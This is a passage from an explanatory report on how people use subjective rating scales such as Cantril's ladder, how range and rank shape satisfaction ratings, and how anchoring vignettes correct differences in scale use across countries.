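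People in many other countries also choose less than the maximum. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how much of various good things they would choose for themselves. They then repeated the study in 27 countries with 5,650 people who passed an attention check. On scales from 0 to 100 for happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem, average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness. Even with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, only 29.3% wanted to live forever, and the median ideal lifespan was 120 years.

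This is weaker evidence against the ladder than it looks. A score of 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and someone might sensibly prefer a life where they could grieve for a friend. The top of such a scale is the most of one good thing, which need not be anyone's best outcome. The British results would make sense if some respondents also treated the ladder as a measure of one good thing, although its wording asks for the best life overall.

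Hornsey and colleagues also found that people in holistic countries had lower ideals for themselves, averaging 74.4 against 80.0 elsewhere in the first study and 71.8 against 78.2 in the second. They classed a country as holistic if Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism had been the predominant influence on it, as in Japan or India. If people in these countries apply the same ideals to a ladder, they will place the life they most want on a lower step than people elsewhere do.

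Hornsey and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the alternative explanation, that people in holistic countries avoid high numbers on rating scales. Respondents wrote in their ideal lifespans without using a scale, and the median ideal, assuming eternal youth, was 100 years in holistic countries and 150 elsewhere. People in both groups of countries had similar ideals for society on the same 0–100 scales. People in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest ideals for themselves.

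In South Korea, by contrast, low ideals look more like a reluctance to give high ratings than modest ambitions. Of the 27 countries, it had the lowest average ideals on the 0–100 scales, for both the self and society, but the third-highest ideal IQ, which people wrote in as a number. The cultural difference as a whole probably reflects both reluctance and modest ambitions, and a planner would want to correct only for the reluctance.

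### Telling people what to compare themselves with

A survey can reduce the ambiguity by specifying what the top of the ladder refers to. One ladder in the World Database of Happiness runs from the worst to the best life "you might reasonably expect to have", which rules out fantasies. It has nine steps, and respondents say where their life was for most of the past year. Three studies that used it found averages of 5.4, 6.1 and 6.1. Comparing these with Cantril averages can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the number of steps and the period also differ.

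The wording probably makes people interpret the question more uniformly, but it also makes their endpoints differ more. Someone who has grown up poor and expects to stay poor may reasonably expect very little, and if they already have most of it, they belong near the top of this ladder. Someone with a much better life and excellent prospects could belong near the middle.

*What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?* (2005) reports an experiment on how the reference point affects health ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 1,015 older Americans to one of three versions of a question asking them to rate their health from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). The first version said only "perfect health", the second added "for someone your age", and the third added "for a 20-year-old". The average rating was 73 in the first two versions and 66 in the third.

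Every version puts death at the bottom of the scale and only the top changes, so a higher top should lower the average, as it did in the third version. If people space their ratings evenly, the two averages imply that perfect health for someone their own age is about 66/73, or 90%, of perfect health for a 20-year-old. That percentage might be lower for an 85-year-old and higher for a 60-year-old.

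Some people apparently read "perfect health" as perfect health for their age, and others did not. The identical averages for the first two versions suggest that people adjusted for age. But ratings varied with age only when the question left out "for someone your age", which would not have happened if everyone had adjusted, although the evidence for this difference was statistically weak. Two people of the same age and in the same health could therefore give different ratings because they had understood the question differently.

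### The best and worst periods people remember

Jan Bernheim's Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA) restores a version of Cantril's first step, using memories instead of hopes. Verhofstadt, Bleys and Van Ootegem (2018), in *Comparing the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA) to a Conventional Happiness Question*, tried it on a broad sample of people in Flanders. Respondents recalled the best period of their lives, ticked which of 13 listed factors had contributed to it, and gave their age at the time and how long it had lasted. They did the same for the worst period, then rated the past two weeks against both, from −5 to +5. The survey also included a conventional happiness question with the same range, from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

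People gave an average of 1.80 on Bernheim's scale and 2.30 on the conventional one. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59, so they are related but far from interchangeable. The average may have been lower on Bernheim's scale because people compared the present with their best period, and a person can be very happy but less happy than they were then.

Family (66%) and relationships (63%) were the most common factors in the best period, while health (35%) and personal events (30%) were the most common in the worst. The best period lasted 3.5 years on average and the worst 1.5. Verhofstadt and colleagues note that hospital patients in Germany named similar things, such as love, the birth of a child, serious disease and the loss of a loved one. In *A Content Analysis of the Self-Defined End-Anchors for Bernheim’s ACSA Scale* (Møller and Theuns, 2013), 1,020 South African township residents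 described their best and worst periods in their own words. Many descriptions also concerned family life, along with income and housing.

Verhofstadt and colleagues conclude that the anchors are universal, and *The Best and Worst Times of Life for South Africans* makes a similar claim from a nationally representative survey. Their argument has the same gap as Easterlin's, because people who name the same factor may have been through very different things. In Flanders the factors also changed with age, so a −5 may stand for a failed year at university or for cancer. Health played a part in the worst period for 46% of people over 60 and 28% of those aged 30 or younger. Their studies played a part for 21% of the younger group and 4% of the older one.

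Supporters of the method expected it to remove the influence of temperament. A cheerful person's best and worst periods should both feel better than a gloomy person's, so comparing the present with the two should cancel the difference, much as range normalization cancels an arbitrary zero and unit. The German study gave this some support. Age, sex and the loss of a partner all predicted answers to a conventional question, but only unemployment predicted answers on Bernheim's scale. In Flanders, however, when Verhofstadt and colleagues accounted for personality traits and more details of people's lives, personality helped explain the answers, so the cancelling was incomplete at best.

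Many people also place themselves at the very top when the endpoints are remembered. *Between pleasure and pain*, a column in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, reports that 25% of people in a national survey answered +5 in late 2017, and 18% did in late 2019. About 1% answered −5 each time. A planner who normalized these answers would give everyone at +5 the maximum score, whether their best period was wonderful or merely less bad than the rest of their lives, and would have no way to record that any of them could become better off.

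This problem is likely to be worst for people who have not yet experienced much of what life could offer. Mark Fabian, who studies well-being, prefers asking respondents to imagine possibilities as well as remember their past, and thinks this matters especially for young people and in developing countries. A 20-year-old whose best year so far was the past one would answer +5 on Bernheim's scale, but might choose a 6 on Cantril's ladder after describing the career and family they hope to have.

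## Laboratory experiments on how range and rank shape ratings

Two people whose ladders have the same top and bottom could still rate the same life differently. Experiments suggest that a rating depends partly on where something lies between the best and worst a person has in mind, and partly on how many of the other things they have in mind are worse. These two influences are easier to separate in a laboratory than in a survey about real lives, because researchers can choose which things people compare.

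### Range-frequency theory

According to an older account, adaptation-level theory, people judge things by how far they are above or below the average of everything relevant they have come across. The psychologist Allen Parducci and his colleagues reported in 1960 that the neutral point on people's scales was not at the average. It was between the midpoint of the range and the median, which has as many cases above it as below. Parducci's range-frequency theory explains this as a compromise between two ways of judging. Smith, Diener and Wedell, in *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness* (1989), apply the theory to happiness. In slightly simplified notation, it consists of three formulas:

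R = (S − S<sub>min</sub>) / (S<sub>max</sub> − S<sub>min</sub>)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

J = wR + (1 − w)F

S is the value of an event to the person, and S<sub>min</sub> and S<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest values they have in mind. The *range value* R is calculated in the same way as in range normalization. N is the number of events, and ranks count up from the worst, so the *frequency value* F is the share of the other events that are worse than this one. The judgement J is an average of R and F, weighted by w. On a scale from 1 to 11, the person's rating is 1 + 10J. In experiments with simple stimuli, estimates of w have often been close to 0.5.

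Suppose an event is halfway up the range and w is 0.5. If 80% of the other events are worse, J is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the rating is 7.5. If only 20% are worse, J is 0.35 and the rating is 4.5. The ratings differ by three points even though the event and both endpoints are the same.

A single extreme event can also change the ratings of all the others. The table starts with six evenly spaced events, then adds either one wonderful event or one terrible one, keeping w at 0.5.

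| Latent level of the event | Rating among the six | With a wonderful event added | With a terrible event added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | – | 11.0 | – |
| 100 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| −100 | – | – | 1.0 |
| **Average rating** | **6.0** | **5.3** | **6.7** |

Adding the wonderful event lowers every other rating except the one at the bottom. It also lowers the average rating, although the average event is now better. Adding the terrible event does the reverse. Most of the change comes from the range. The wonderful event would lower the rating of the event at 100 from 11 to 6 if people judged by range alone, but only to 9.3 if they judged by rank alone.

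Parducci drew the odd conclusion that people would be happier if they gave up rare, wonderful experiences. He recommended a *negatively skewed* life, in which most events are near the top of the range and a few are far below, rather than a *positively skewed* one, in which most are near the bottom and a few are far above.

People do not seem to plan for the highest average rating. Smith and colleagues describe a 1975 study by Philip Brickman, who asked people to spread an imaginary $120 over 24 days. Most chose to spend little on most days so that they could splurge on a few. Nobody chose a negatively skewed budget, with higher spending on most days and little on a few. But when Brickman asked people in a separate experiment to judge both kinds of budget, the negatively skewed ones got the highest average rating. Smith and colleagues suggest that people choosing between two budgets judge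 both on one common range, where the negatively skewed budget never gets near the top. A planner who relied on people's ratings could therefore give them a different budget from the one they would choose.

### Test scores and tips

Smith and colleagues tested the theory on 158 students at the University of Illinois. They showed each student a distribution of test scores or tips and asked how satisfied the student would be, on a scale from 1 to 11, with each of six values spaced evenly across it. Sometimes they described the distribution as the student's own scores over a two-semester course or tips from a series of university functions, and sometimes as the scores or tips of a group of similar students.

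The experiment used three distributions of test scores. One was positively skewed and averaged 33. Another covered the same range but was negatively skewed and averaged 37. The third was also negatively skewed, but its scores were lower, so it also averaged 33. The tips had the same proportions. Each student saw one of these distributions twice, once for their own events and once for other people's.

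Students gave the same amount a higher rating in the positively skewed distribution than in the negatively skewed one with the same range, particularly if it was near the middle. Overall satisfaction went the other way:

| Measure of overall satisfaction | Positive skew, average 33 | Negative skew, average 37 | Negative skew, average 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own events, rated as a whole | 6.13 | 6.69 | 6.72 |
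| Own events, average of separate ratings | 5.88 | 6.28 | 6.41 |
| Other people's events, average of separate ratings | 5.58 | 6.41 | 6.32 |

In every row, the first figure differs significantly from the other two, which do not differ significantly from each other. Adaptation-level theory can't explain the gap between the two distributions that average 33, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The similarity of the last two columns matters more for comparisons between people. The scores in the last column were lower, but the students' ratings of events at matching positions differed by only 0.11 on average. Their ratings therefore contained almost no information about whether the scores were high or low in absolute terms. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, since the events were imaginary and the students could see the whole distribution, with its average prominently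 displayed.

The fitted weight on rank was 0.71 when students compared events in their own lives and 0.47 when they compared themselves with other people. With these weights, an event halfway up the range of a person's own events would get an 8.1 if 80% of the others were worse and a 3.9 if 20% were. In a comparison with other people, the ratings would be 7.4 and 4.6. Smith and colleagues had not expected the weights to differ and speculate that weighing rank heavily protects people against unhappiness. If people judged by rank alone, their average rating would always be in the middle of the scale, however bad most of the events were.

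Unexpectedly, the students also appeared to imagine better and worse events than the ones on the page, especially when all the events on the page were their own. Smith and colleagues suggest that events spread over many people look more like the full range of what can happen. The students therefore seem to have partly chosen their own endpoints, even though the experiment supplied both.

Smith and colleagues also give an example in which average satisfaction correctly identifies the better-paid group, but the satisfaction of two people on the same salary differs by 20 points. Two groups of 11 employees have salaries that cover the same range, but most are low in one group and high in the other. With w at 0.5, average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100 is 43.7 in the low-paid group and 56.3 in the high-paid group. In the low-paid group, a person whose salary is 40% of the way up the range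 earns more than 60% of their colleagues and has a satisfaction of 50. In the high-paid group, a person on the same salary earns more than 20% of their colleagues and has a satisfaction of 30.

### The dispute over salaries

Researchers have recently disputed whether rank matters at all. In *Which social comparisons influence happiness with unequal pay*, Putnam-Farr and Morewedge (2021) argue that people compare their pay mainly with the average and the nearest extreme, which is the highest salary for those paid above average and the lowest for those paid below it. In eight experiments, the two researchers found no evidence that rank made a difference. If they are right, a planner who knew the average and the endpoints of each person's comparisons would know most of what shapes the ratings.

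Wort, Walasek and Brown (2022), in *Rank-Based Alternatives to Mean-Based Ensemble Models of Satisfaction With Earnings*, reply that rank could explain the same results. They propose that people infer a distribution from the amounts they see, then judge each amount by its rank in it. Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, illustrate a similar idea with children's heights. A child of 140 cm ranks in the middle of three if the others are 138 cm and 155 cm. But someone who expects classroom heights to follow a bell curve will assume that several unseen children are between 140 cm and 155 cm, and will place the child only about a third of the way up. The extremes can therefore affect ratings even if people judge only by rank.

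Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, tested these ideas against each other. They recruited 325 people through Reddit and Twitter, asked them to imagine learning what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned, and had them rate how happy they would be with each salary, from 1 to 7. The two versions of the list both ran from $40,000 to $52,000, so $46,000 was halfway between the extremes in each, but it ranked 9th from the bottom in one and 14th in the other. If range and rank are weighted equally, range-frequency theory predicts ratings for $46,000 of about 3.6 in the first version and 4.4 in the second.

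People rated $46,000 significantly higher on the list where it ranked 14th. Comparison with the average can't explain this, because the average salary on that list was slightly higher. But they rated $42,000 and $50,000 higher on the other list, where those salaries ranked higher. Theories that use only the average and the extremes can't explain this pattern, and neither can Wort and colleagues' theory if people infer a bell curve, because the bell curves for the two lists would be nearly identical.

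In a second experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere held rank constant and changed the extremes. They gave 607 people, mostly students, lists of 19 salaries. The lowest salary was $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest was $52,000 or $70,000, but 13 of the other salaries had the same ranks on every list. One of them, $46,000, was always 10th, but it was 77% of the way from the lowest salary to the highest on the list that ran from $26,000 to $52,000, and 20% of the way on the list that ran from $40,000 to $70,000. People gave the 13 shared salaries their highest ratings on the first of these lists and their lowest on the second. Raising the highest salary also lowered the ratings of salaries below the average, contrary to Putnam-Farr and Morewedge's account.

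These experiments are good evidence that both range and rank affect ratings, although the extremes had smaller effects than the simple formula predicts. The main analyses also excluded many people, 104 in the first experiment and 107 in the second, because their answers followed unusual patterns. In the first experiment, this removed 64 people from one version and 40 from the other, which weakens the random assignment.

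Of the 104 people, 34 rated every salary a 1 and 14 rated every salary a 7, and their answers were excluded. Some of those who gave only 1s commented that nobody could live on such low pay, while some who gave only 7s found the same salaries unbelievably high. These people seem to have ignored the extremes on the page and judged the salaries against their own.

Income had a similar but milder effect on the rest. Among the 191 full-time workers in the first experiment, including those with unusual answers, people who earned more than $52,000 were less satisfied with the listed salaries than people who earned less. Birnbaum and Rouvere estimated the range of salaries each income group had in mind, which ran from about $27,000 to $58,000 for people earning under $40,000 and from $39,000 to $69,000 for people earning $85,000 or more. They advise caution about estimates outside the salaries they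 tested. The $69,000 upper endpoint is hard to take literally because everyone in that group earned more, but the endpoints plausibly rise with income.

In Birnbaum and Rouvere's later paper, *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects* (2025), the same people rated salaries in several contexts and sometimes gave a lower salary a higher rating, as an extended version of the theory predicted. But people who imagined having the lowest salary in a firm were less satisfied the more its best-paid employee earned. The basic formula doesn't allow this, because R and F are both 0 for the lowest salary, however high the top salary is. Birnbaum and Rouvere conclude that people also react to unfairness. Even a rating at the bottom of a scale may therefore depend on what other people have.

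*Does Wage Rank Affect Employees' Well-being?* combines an experiment with data on 16,000 British employees, and finds that satisfaction depends on the rank of someone's wage within a comparison group as well as on simple relative pay. Wage rank isn't randomly assigned at work, so the employee data alone can't show that rank affects satisfaction.

### Beliefs about other universities

Respondents in most real surveys have no list, so they compare their own situation with what they believe about other people's, and those beliefs may be wrong. Brown, Wood and colleagues studied this with questions from Britain's National Student Survey, which asks students whether they agree with statements such as "Feedback on my work has been prompt".

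Researchers first gave 152 students lists of possible waiting times for feedback. Two of the lists had the same average and both ran from 9 to 63 days. Students were less dissatisfied with a 23-day wait on the list where it was the second shortest than on the other, where it was the fifth shortest. They were more dissatisfied with a 49-day wait on the first of these lists, where it was the second longest, than on the other, where it was the fifth longest.

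Next, the researchers asked 171 other students how long universities across Britain took to give feedback. Each student made nine estimates, such as how fast a university would have to be to beat 90 out of 100 others. The researchers used these to reconstruct the distribution the student believed in, and then located the student's own usual wait within it. One student, who usually waited seven days, believed that half of all students waited 13 days or less and that about 17% waited less than seven.

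One in ten students thought the median wait for feedback elsewhere was at least 40 days, and another one in ten thought it was nine days or less. Dissatisfaction with feedback had a correlation of 0.40 with a student's believed rank, but only 0.17 with their reported wait. Once the researchers accounted for believed rank, the reported wait no longer predicted dissatisfaction. They found the same pattern for how many lecturers were interesting. But for ease of contacting staff, students' reported experience still mattered, and the evidence that rank mattered was weak.

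If beliefs about other universities cause the dissatisfaction, two students who wait equally long can give different ratings because one of them is misinformed. But the dissatisfaction could also cause the beliefs, if annoyed students assume that everyone else gets faster feedback. Brown and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that asking about other universities may have made students think about them more than they normally would.

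Brown and colleagues also found effects on what people said they would do. They gave 85 students one of two lists of waiting times, both running from 9 to 63 days, and asked which waits would make them complain. Excluding those who would always or never complain, students said they would start complaining at 31.5 days on average when most of the waits were short, and at 47.4 days when most were long. An AI system or planner that used complaints to judge how much something mattered would have misjudged many of these students, even though they all saw the same shortest and longest waits.

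### Asking people how much a range matters

A planner who suspects that people have different ranges could try asking them how much the gap between their worst and best outcomes matters. Decision analysts have tested a similar question within one person's decisions. Suppose someone is choosing a flat by rent and commuting time. An analyst may score each attribute from 0 for the worst flat on the list to 1 for the best, then ask how much weight each attribute should get.

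The right weights depend on the ranges. If rents differ by at most £100, commutes differ by at most 30 minutes, and the two gaps matter equally, each attribute should have a weight of one half. If rents on a new list differ by up to £200 and the person still values each pound the same, rent should count twice as much as commuting, with weights of two-thirds and one-third. Someone who keeps the weights equal has in effect halved the value of a pound.

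Critics of asking people directly for weights had raised this objection by the late 1970s, when Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested it with choices of apartments and sites for gas plants. Von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. The error was larger when people stated the ratios between weights directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression. In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the weights people gave when asked directly for importance did not change with the range.

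This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct range normalization by asking people how much their whole range matters. Range normalization gives people with a wide range less influence, and they stay underweighted if the weight they state doesn't rise enough to compensate. However, the experiments were about trade-offs within one person's decision, and people might do better when asked about their own best and worst possible lives.

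### Why equal endpoints are not enough

In the earlier example, Ana values policy P at 60 and policy Q at 50, while Ben values P at 40 and Q at 55. If both now have endpoints of 0 and 100, their range-normalized utilities sum to 1.00 for P and 1.05 for Q, so Q wins, as it does in latent units.

But suppose their ratings follow range-frequency theory with w at 0.5. Half of the lives in Ana's comparison set are between 50 and 60, while only 5% of those in Ben's are between 40 and 55. Moving from P to Q lowers Ana's range value by 0.10 and her frequency value by 0.50, so her rating falls by 0.30 of the scale. Ben's range value rises by 0.15 and his frequency value by 0.05, so his rating rises by only 0.10. The sum of their ratings is now 0.20 higher in P than in Q, even though both people have the same endpoints and report honestly.

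Ana's loss looks large because it puts her below many of the lives she compares hers with. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) attribute effects of this kind to how people turn a subjective value into a response. If that explanation is right, her rating exaggerates how much worse off she would be.

In the formula, rank makes no difference at the endpoints, where R and F are both 0 or both 1. It matters most in between, where most people place their lives. Someone halfway between their worst and best could choose anything from 2.5 to 7.5 on a 0–10 ladder, depending on how many of the lives they have in mind are worse. Benjamin and colleagues found nearly straight lines between the ratings of demographic groups, but rank could still affect individuals this way, because the ratings of people whose comparisons bunch up in different places can average out to a straight line.

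A planner could try to give everyone the same comparisons by asking them to rate the same list of outcomes. This would probably help, since the lists in these experiments clearly influenced people's ratings. But it would not work for everyone, because the people who rated every salary a 1 or a 7 had also seen a list.

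## Anchoring vignettes: the method and what cross-country surveys found

Researchers who use anchoring vignettes ask everyone to rate the same fictional people, then use those ratings to correct how respondents rate themselves. If one respondent gives the person in a vignette an 8 and another gives the same person a 6, the two are probably using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust their self-ratings for that difference.

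King, Murray and colleagues (2004) set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They take one of their motivating examples from the economist Amartya Sen. Among Indian states, Kerala has the longest life expectancy but also by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report very little illness. Americans report even more than Keralans, so a ranking by self-reported health would put Bihar well ahead of the United States.

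King and colleagues saw two weaknesses in self-anchored scales like Cantril's ladder. These scales depend on the most extreme examples each person can think of, which often makes the answers less reliable, and some people know of more extreme examples than others. Vignettes can describe cases from the middle of the scale, where most respondents are, and everyone rates the same cases.

The main example concerns political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Each of the five vignettes describes someone without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could help but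 put industrial development first. Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". Respondents rate how much say each of these people has, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and rate themselves on the same scale.

Respondents rate themselves first, so that the vignettes do not influence the self-rating, and then rate the vignettes in random order. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a question-and-answer guide to the method, warns that people who see the vignettes in order of severity may simply put one in each category. *Global patterns of healthy life expectancy in the year 2002* draws on World Health Organization (WHO) surveys with vignettes in 61 countries, but leaves out the American postal survey because that survey presented the vignettes in order of severity.

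The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means each person uses the scale in the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. It would fail if respondents required more influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to rate Alison that way. *Vignette equivalence* means everyone perceives a vignette as showing the same latent level, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal contacts. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found that neither assumption held across eight countries in Africa and Asia.

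### Placing a person among the vignettes

The simpler of King and colleagues' two methods uses only the order of a person's ratings. Suppose there are two vignettes. Call a respondent's rating of the worse-off character z<sub>1</sub>, the rating of the better-off character z<sub>2</sub>, and the self-rating y. Researchers replace y with a position C:

| Self-rating | C |
|---|---|
| Below z<sub>1</sub> | 1 |
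| Equal to z<sub>1</sub> | 2 |
| Between z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> | 3 |
| Equal to z<sub>2</sub> | 4 |
| Above z<sub>2</sub> | 5 |

J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions, so the five vignettes on political efficacy give 11. The method is *nonparametric*, meaning it assumes no particular mathematical form for people's reporting functions.

Ties make the position less certain. If someone gives both characters a 5 and also gives themselves a 5, C could be 2, 3 or 4, so researchers can record only that range. King and colleagues group vignettes that a respondent puts in the wrong order and treat them as tied. A tie doesn't affect C if the self-rating is above or below all the tied vignettes.

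Now suppose one woman rates the two characters 3 and 7 and herself 6, while a man rates them 2 and 6 and himself 5. Her self-rating is higher, but both people have a C of 3. If each of them spaces the steps of the scale evenly, a formula that King and colleagues use to explain their approach gives a more exact comparison:

position = (y − z<sub>1</sub>) / (z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>)

The woman's position is (6 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.75, and the man's is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. Although the man rated himself and both characters one point lower than the woman did, both people stand three-quarters of the way from the worse-off character to the better-off one.

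This is the formula for range normalization, but it uses two shared cases inside the scale instead of each person's private endpoints. People can also place themselves outside the range set by the two characters. A woman who rated the characters 3 and 7 and herself 8 would have a position of 1.25.

The formula also corrects a stretch. A and B from the first example are both at a latent level of 65, but A's ladder runs from 20 to 80 and B's from 0 to 100. Suppose they rate characters whose latent levels are 41 and 77:

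| | Worse-off character | Better-off character | Self | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 4.1 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 0.67 |

Their positions are equal, as they should be. The same correction fixes the earlier mistake about the plan that raised A's rating by 2 steps and lowered B's by 1.5. A rates the two characters 6 steps apart, and B rates them 3.6 apart. As fractions of these distances, A gains 0.33 and B loses 0.42, so the plan does more harm than good.

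The positions from 1 to 5 could not have shown this, because they give only an order. Someone just above the worse-off character and someone just below the better-off one both get a 3. A planner needs the formula to add up gains and losses, and so has to assume that people space their steps evenly.

### Estimating where each answer begins

King and colleagues' second method is a statistical model that uses tied and misordered ratings and does not require every respondent to rate vignettes. It extends the *ordered probit*, a standard model for answers in ordered categories. The standard version assumes that everyone moves from one answer to the next at the same latent levels, called *thresholds*, but King and colleagues let the thresholds differ between respondents. They give the analogy of asking people whether they are a child, a young adult, middle-aged or elderly. In a country where lives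 are short, "elderly" might begin at 40, so the same answer would imply a different age there than in the United States.

For person i, the model has four parts:

- **Latent level:** μ<sub>i</sub> = X<sub>i</sub>β + η<sub>i</sub>. X<sub>i</sub> lists measured characteristics such as country, age, sex and education, and β gives the effect of each on the latent level. η<sub>i</sub> covers unmeasured influences, which researchers can estimate only if they ask more than one question about the same thing.
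- **Perceived level:** Y\*<sub>i</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + random error. The error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.
- **Answer:** person i chooses category k if Y\*<sub>i</sub> lies between the thresholds τ<sub>i,k−1</sub> and τ<sub>i,k</sub>.
- **Thresholds:** τ<sub>i,1</sub> = γ<sub>1</sub>V<sub>i</sub>, and each later threshold is τ<sub>i,k</sub> = τ<sub>i,k−1</sub> + exp(γ<sub>k</sub>V<sub>i</sub>). V<sub>i</sub> is another list of characteristics, which may be the same as X<sub>i</sub>, and the γs give their effects on the thresholds. The exponential function is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order.

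For the vignettes, person i perceives character j at θ<sub>j</sub> plus a random error, then chooses a category using the same thresholds, the γs, as in the self-rating. θ<sub>j</sub> has no subscript i because the model assumes that the character's level is the same for everyone (vignette equivalence). The γs are the same for self-ratings and vignette ratings because the model also assumes response consistency.

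Without vignettes, researchers could not reliably tell β from γ. If people in one country choose higher answers, they may have higher latent levels or lower thresholds, and self-ratings fit both explanations about equally well. With vignettes, any systematic difference in how respondents in each country rate Alison or Moses must come from the thresholds. The difference in self-ratings that remains after accounting for thresholds reflects latent levels.

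One vignette is enough to estimate the model, though King and colleagues usually asked between five and seven. Vignettes help most when they describe levels close to the respondents' own. In the guide's example, a vignette about someone who can run 500 miles in a day would provide no information about mobility, because everyone would rate that person at the top.

### Political influence and eyesight

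King and colleagues tried the political questions in 2002 on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted out their long-governing party, and nothing similar had happened in China, but the Chinese respondents claimed more say in government than the Mexicans did. With age, sex and education held constant, an ordinary ordered probit put China 0.67 ahead, in units of the model's random error. After the vignette correction, China was 0.36 behind. Both standard errors were below 0.1.

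The estimated thresholds explain the reversal. Chinese respondents switched from "no say at all" to "little say" at a level of influence about 1.06 units lower than Mexican respondents did. In the simpler recoding, 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses, who cannot vote, and all of them get a C of 1, however far below him they are. King and colleagues note that vignettes near the ends of the scale would have been the most useful to add.

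There was no direct measure of political influence to check the result against, and the vignettes cover only influence through elections. King and colleagues were able to check answers about eyesight against an eye test. In surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia, they asked how much difficulty people had recognizing someone they knew across a road. A random half of respondents rated vignettes, and a random half took the eye test.

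Uncorrected answers showed almost no difference in eyesight between China and Slovakia. After the correction, Chinese respondents' eyesight was 0.46 units worse. An eye test also found that the Chinese respondents had worse vision. On average, they could see at 6 metres what someone with normal vision could see at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the Slovaks. This is better evidence for the method than the political result, because the eye test did not depend on how anybody used a rating scale.

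### Health and work disability

*Comparability of self rated health* (Salomon and Tandon, 2004) reports a pilot survey of 3,012 adults in China, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The share who said they had no difficulty moving around ranged from 45% in Sri Lanka to 85% in the Emirates. A subsample of 406 people rated vignettes about mobility, whose characters ranged from a man who runs 20 km twice a week to a woman who can move only her eyelids.

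Sri Lankans tended to rate the same characters less favourably than Chinese respondents did, so different standards may explain part of the gap between the two groups' self-ratings. Older people also rated one of the characters more leniently than younger people did, which makes the comparison between countries harder to interpret because the Chinese sample was older. Salomon and Tandon do not report a corrected ranking of the six countries, and their samples were not nationally representative.

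In *Vignettes and Self-reports of Work Disability in the US and The Netherlands*, Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007) used vignettes to investigate why Dutch people were much more likely than Americans to say that a health problem limited the work they could do, even though the Dutch reported fewer diagnosed illnesses. Among people aged 55 to 64, for example, 16.5% of the Dutch and 28.8% of the Americans had arthritis.

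About 2,000 Dutch people and 672 Americans rated how limited 15 fictional workers were by pain, emotional problems or heart disease. Katie, the mildest pain case, occasionally has back pain that lasts a few days, but has had none for several months. Among the Americans, 38% said she was not limited at all, compared with 25% of the Dutch. The Dutch were also often less likely to call someone severely or extremely limited.

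The Dutch therefore squeezed their answers towards the middle, which is a difference in stretch. But the usual survey question about work disability allows only "yes" or "no", so answers depend on where people draw the line between being limited and not, and the Dutch drew it lower. Kapteyn and colleagues estimated how many Dutch people aged 51 to 64 would answer "yes" if they drew the line where Americans do. They took the American self-ratings from a much larger survey of 15,740 people. The table shows how the estimate depends on which vignettes they used.

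| Vignettes used | Dutch with a work disability | Americans with a work disability | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 35.8% | 22.7% | 13.1 |
| All 15 | 28.3% | 22.8% | 5.5 |
| Emotional problems only | 24.3% | 22.8% | 1.5 |
| Pain only | 28.2% | 22.8% | 5.4 |
| Heart disease only | 32.9% | 22.8% | 10.1 |

The correction more than halved the gap between the two countries but left their ranking unchanged. After applying the same thresholds to both, Kapteyn and colleagues found that work disability was similar among people without pain, but a difference remained among people with pain.

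The last three rows show how much the result depends on the type of health problem in the vignettes. The heart vignettes explain less than a quarter of the original gap, while those about emotional problems explain almost 90% of it. Kapteyn and colleagues had expected people's standards to differ more for conditions that are harder to observe. A more general model with separate thresholds for each type of problem gave nearly the same overall result as the model with all 15 vignettes, so that result seems fairly robust. But a planner who knows how people use a scale on one topic can't safely assume they use it the same way on another.

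Standards also differed within the United States. The least educated Americans required a more serious problem before they called someone limited, so the uncorrected answers understated how much more work disability they had than more educated people. Americans with emotional problems called someone limited for less serious problems than other Americans did, so the uncorrected answers exaggerated the link between emotional problems and work disability.

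### Life satisfaction in ten European countries

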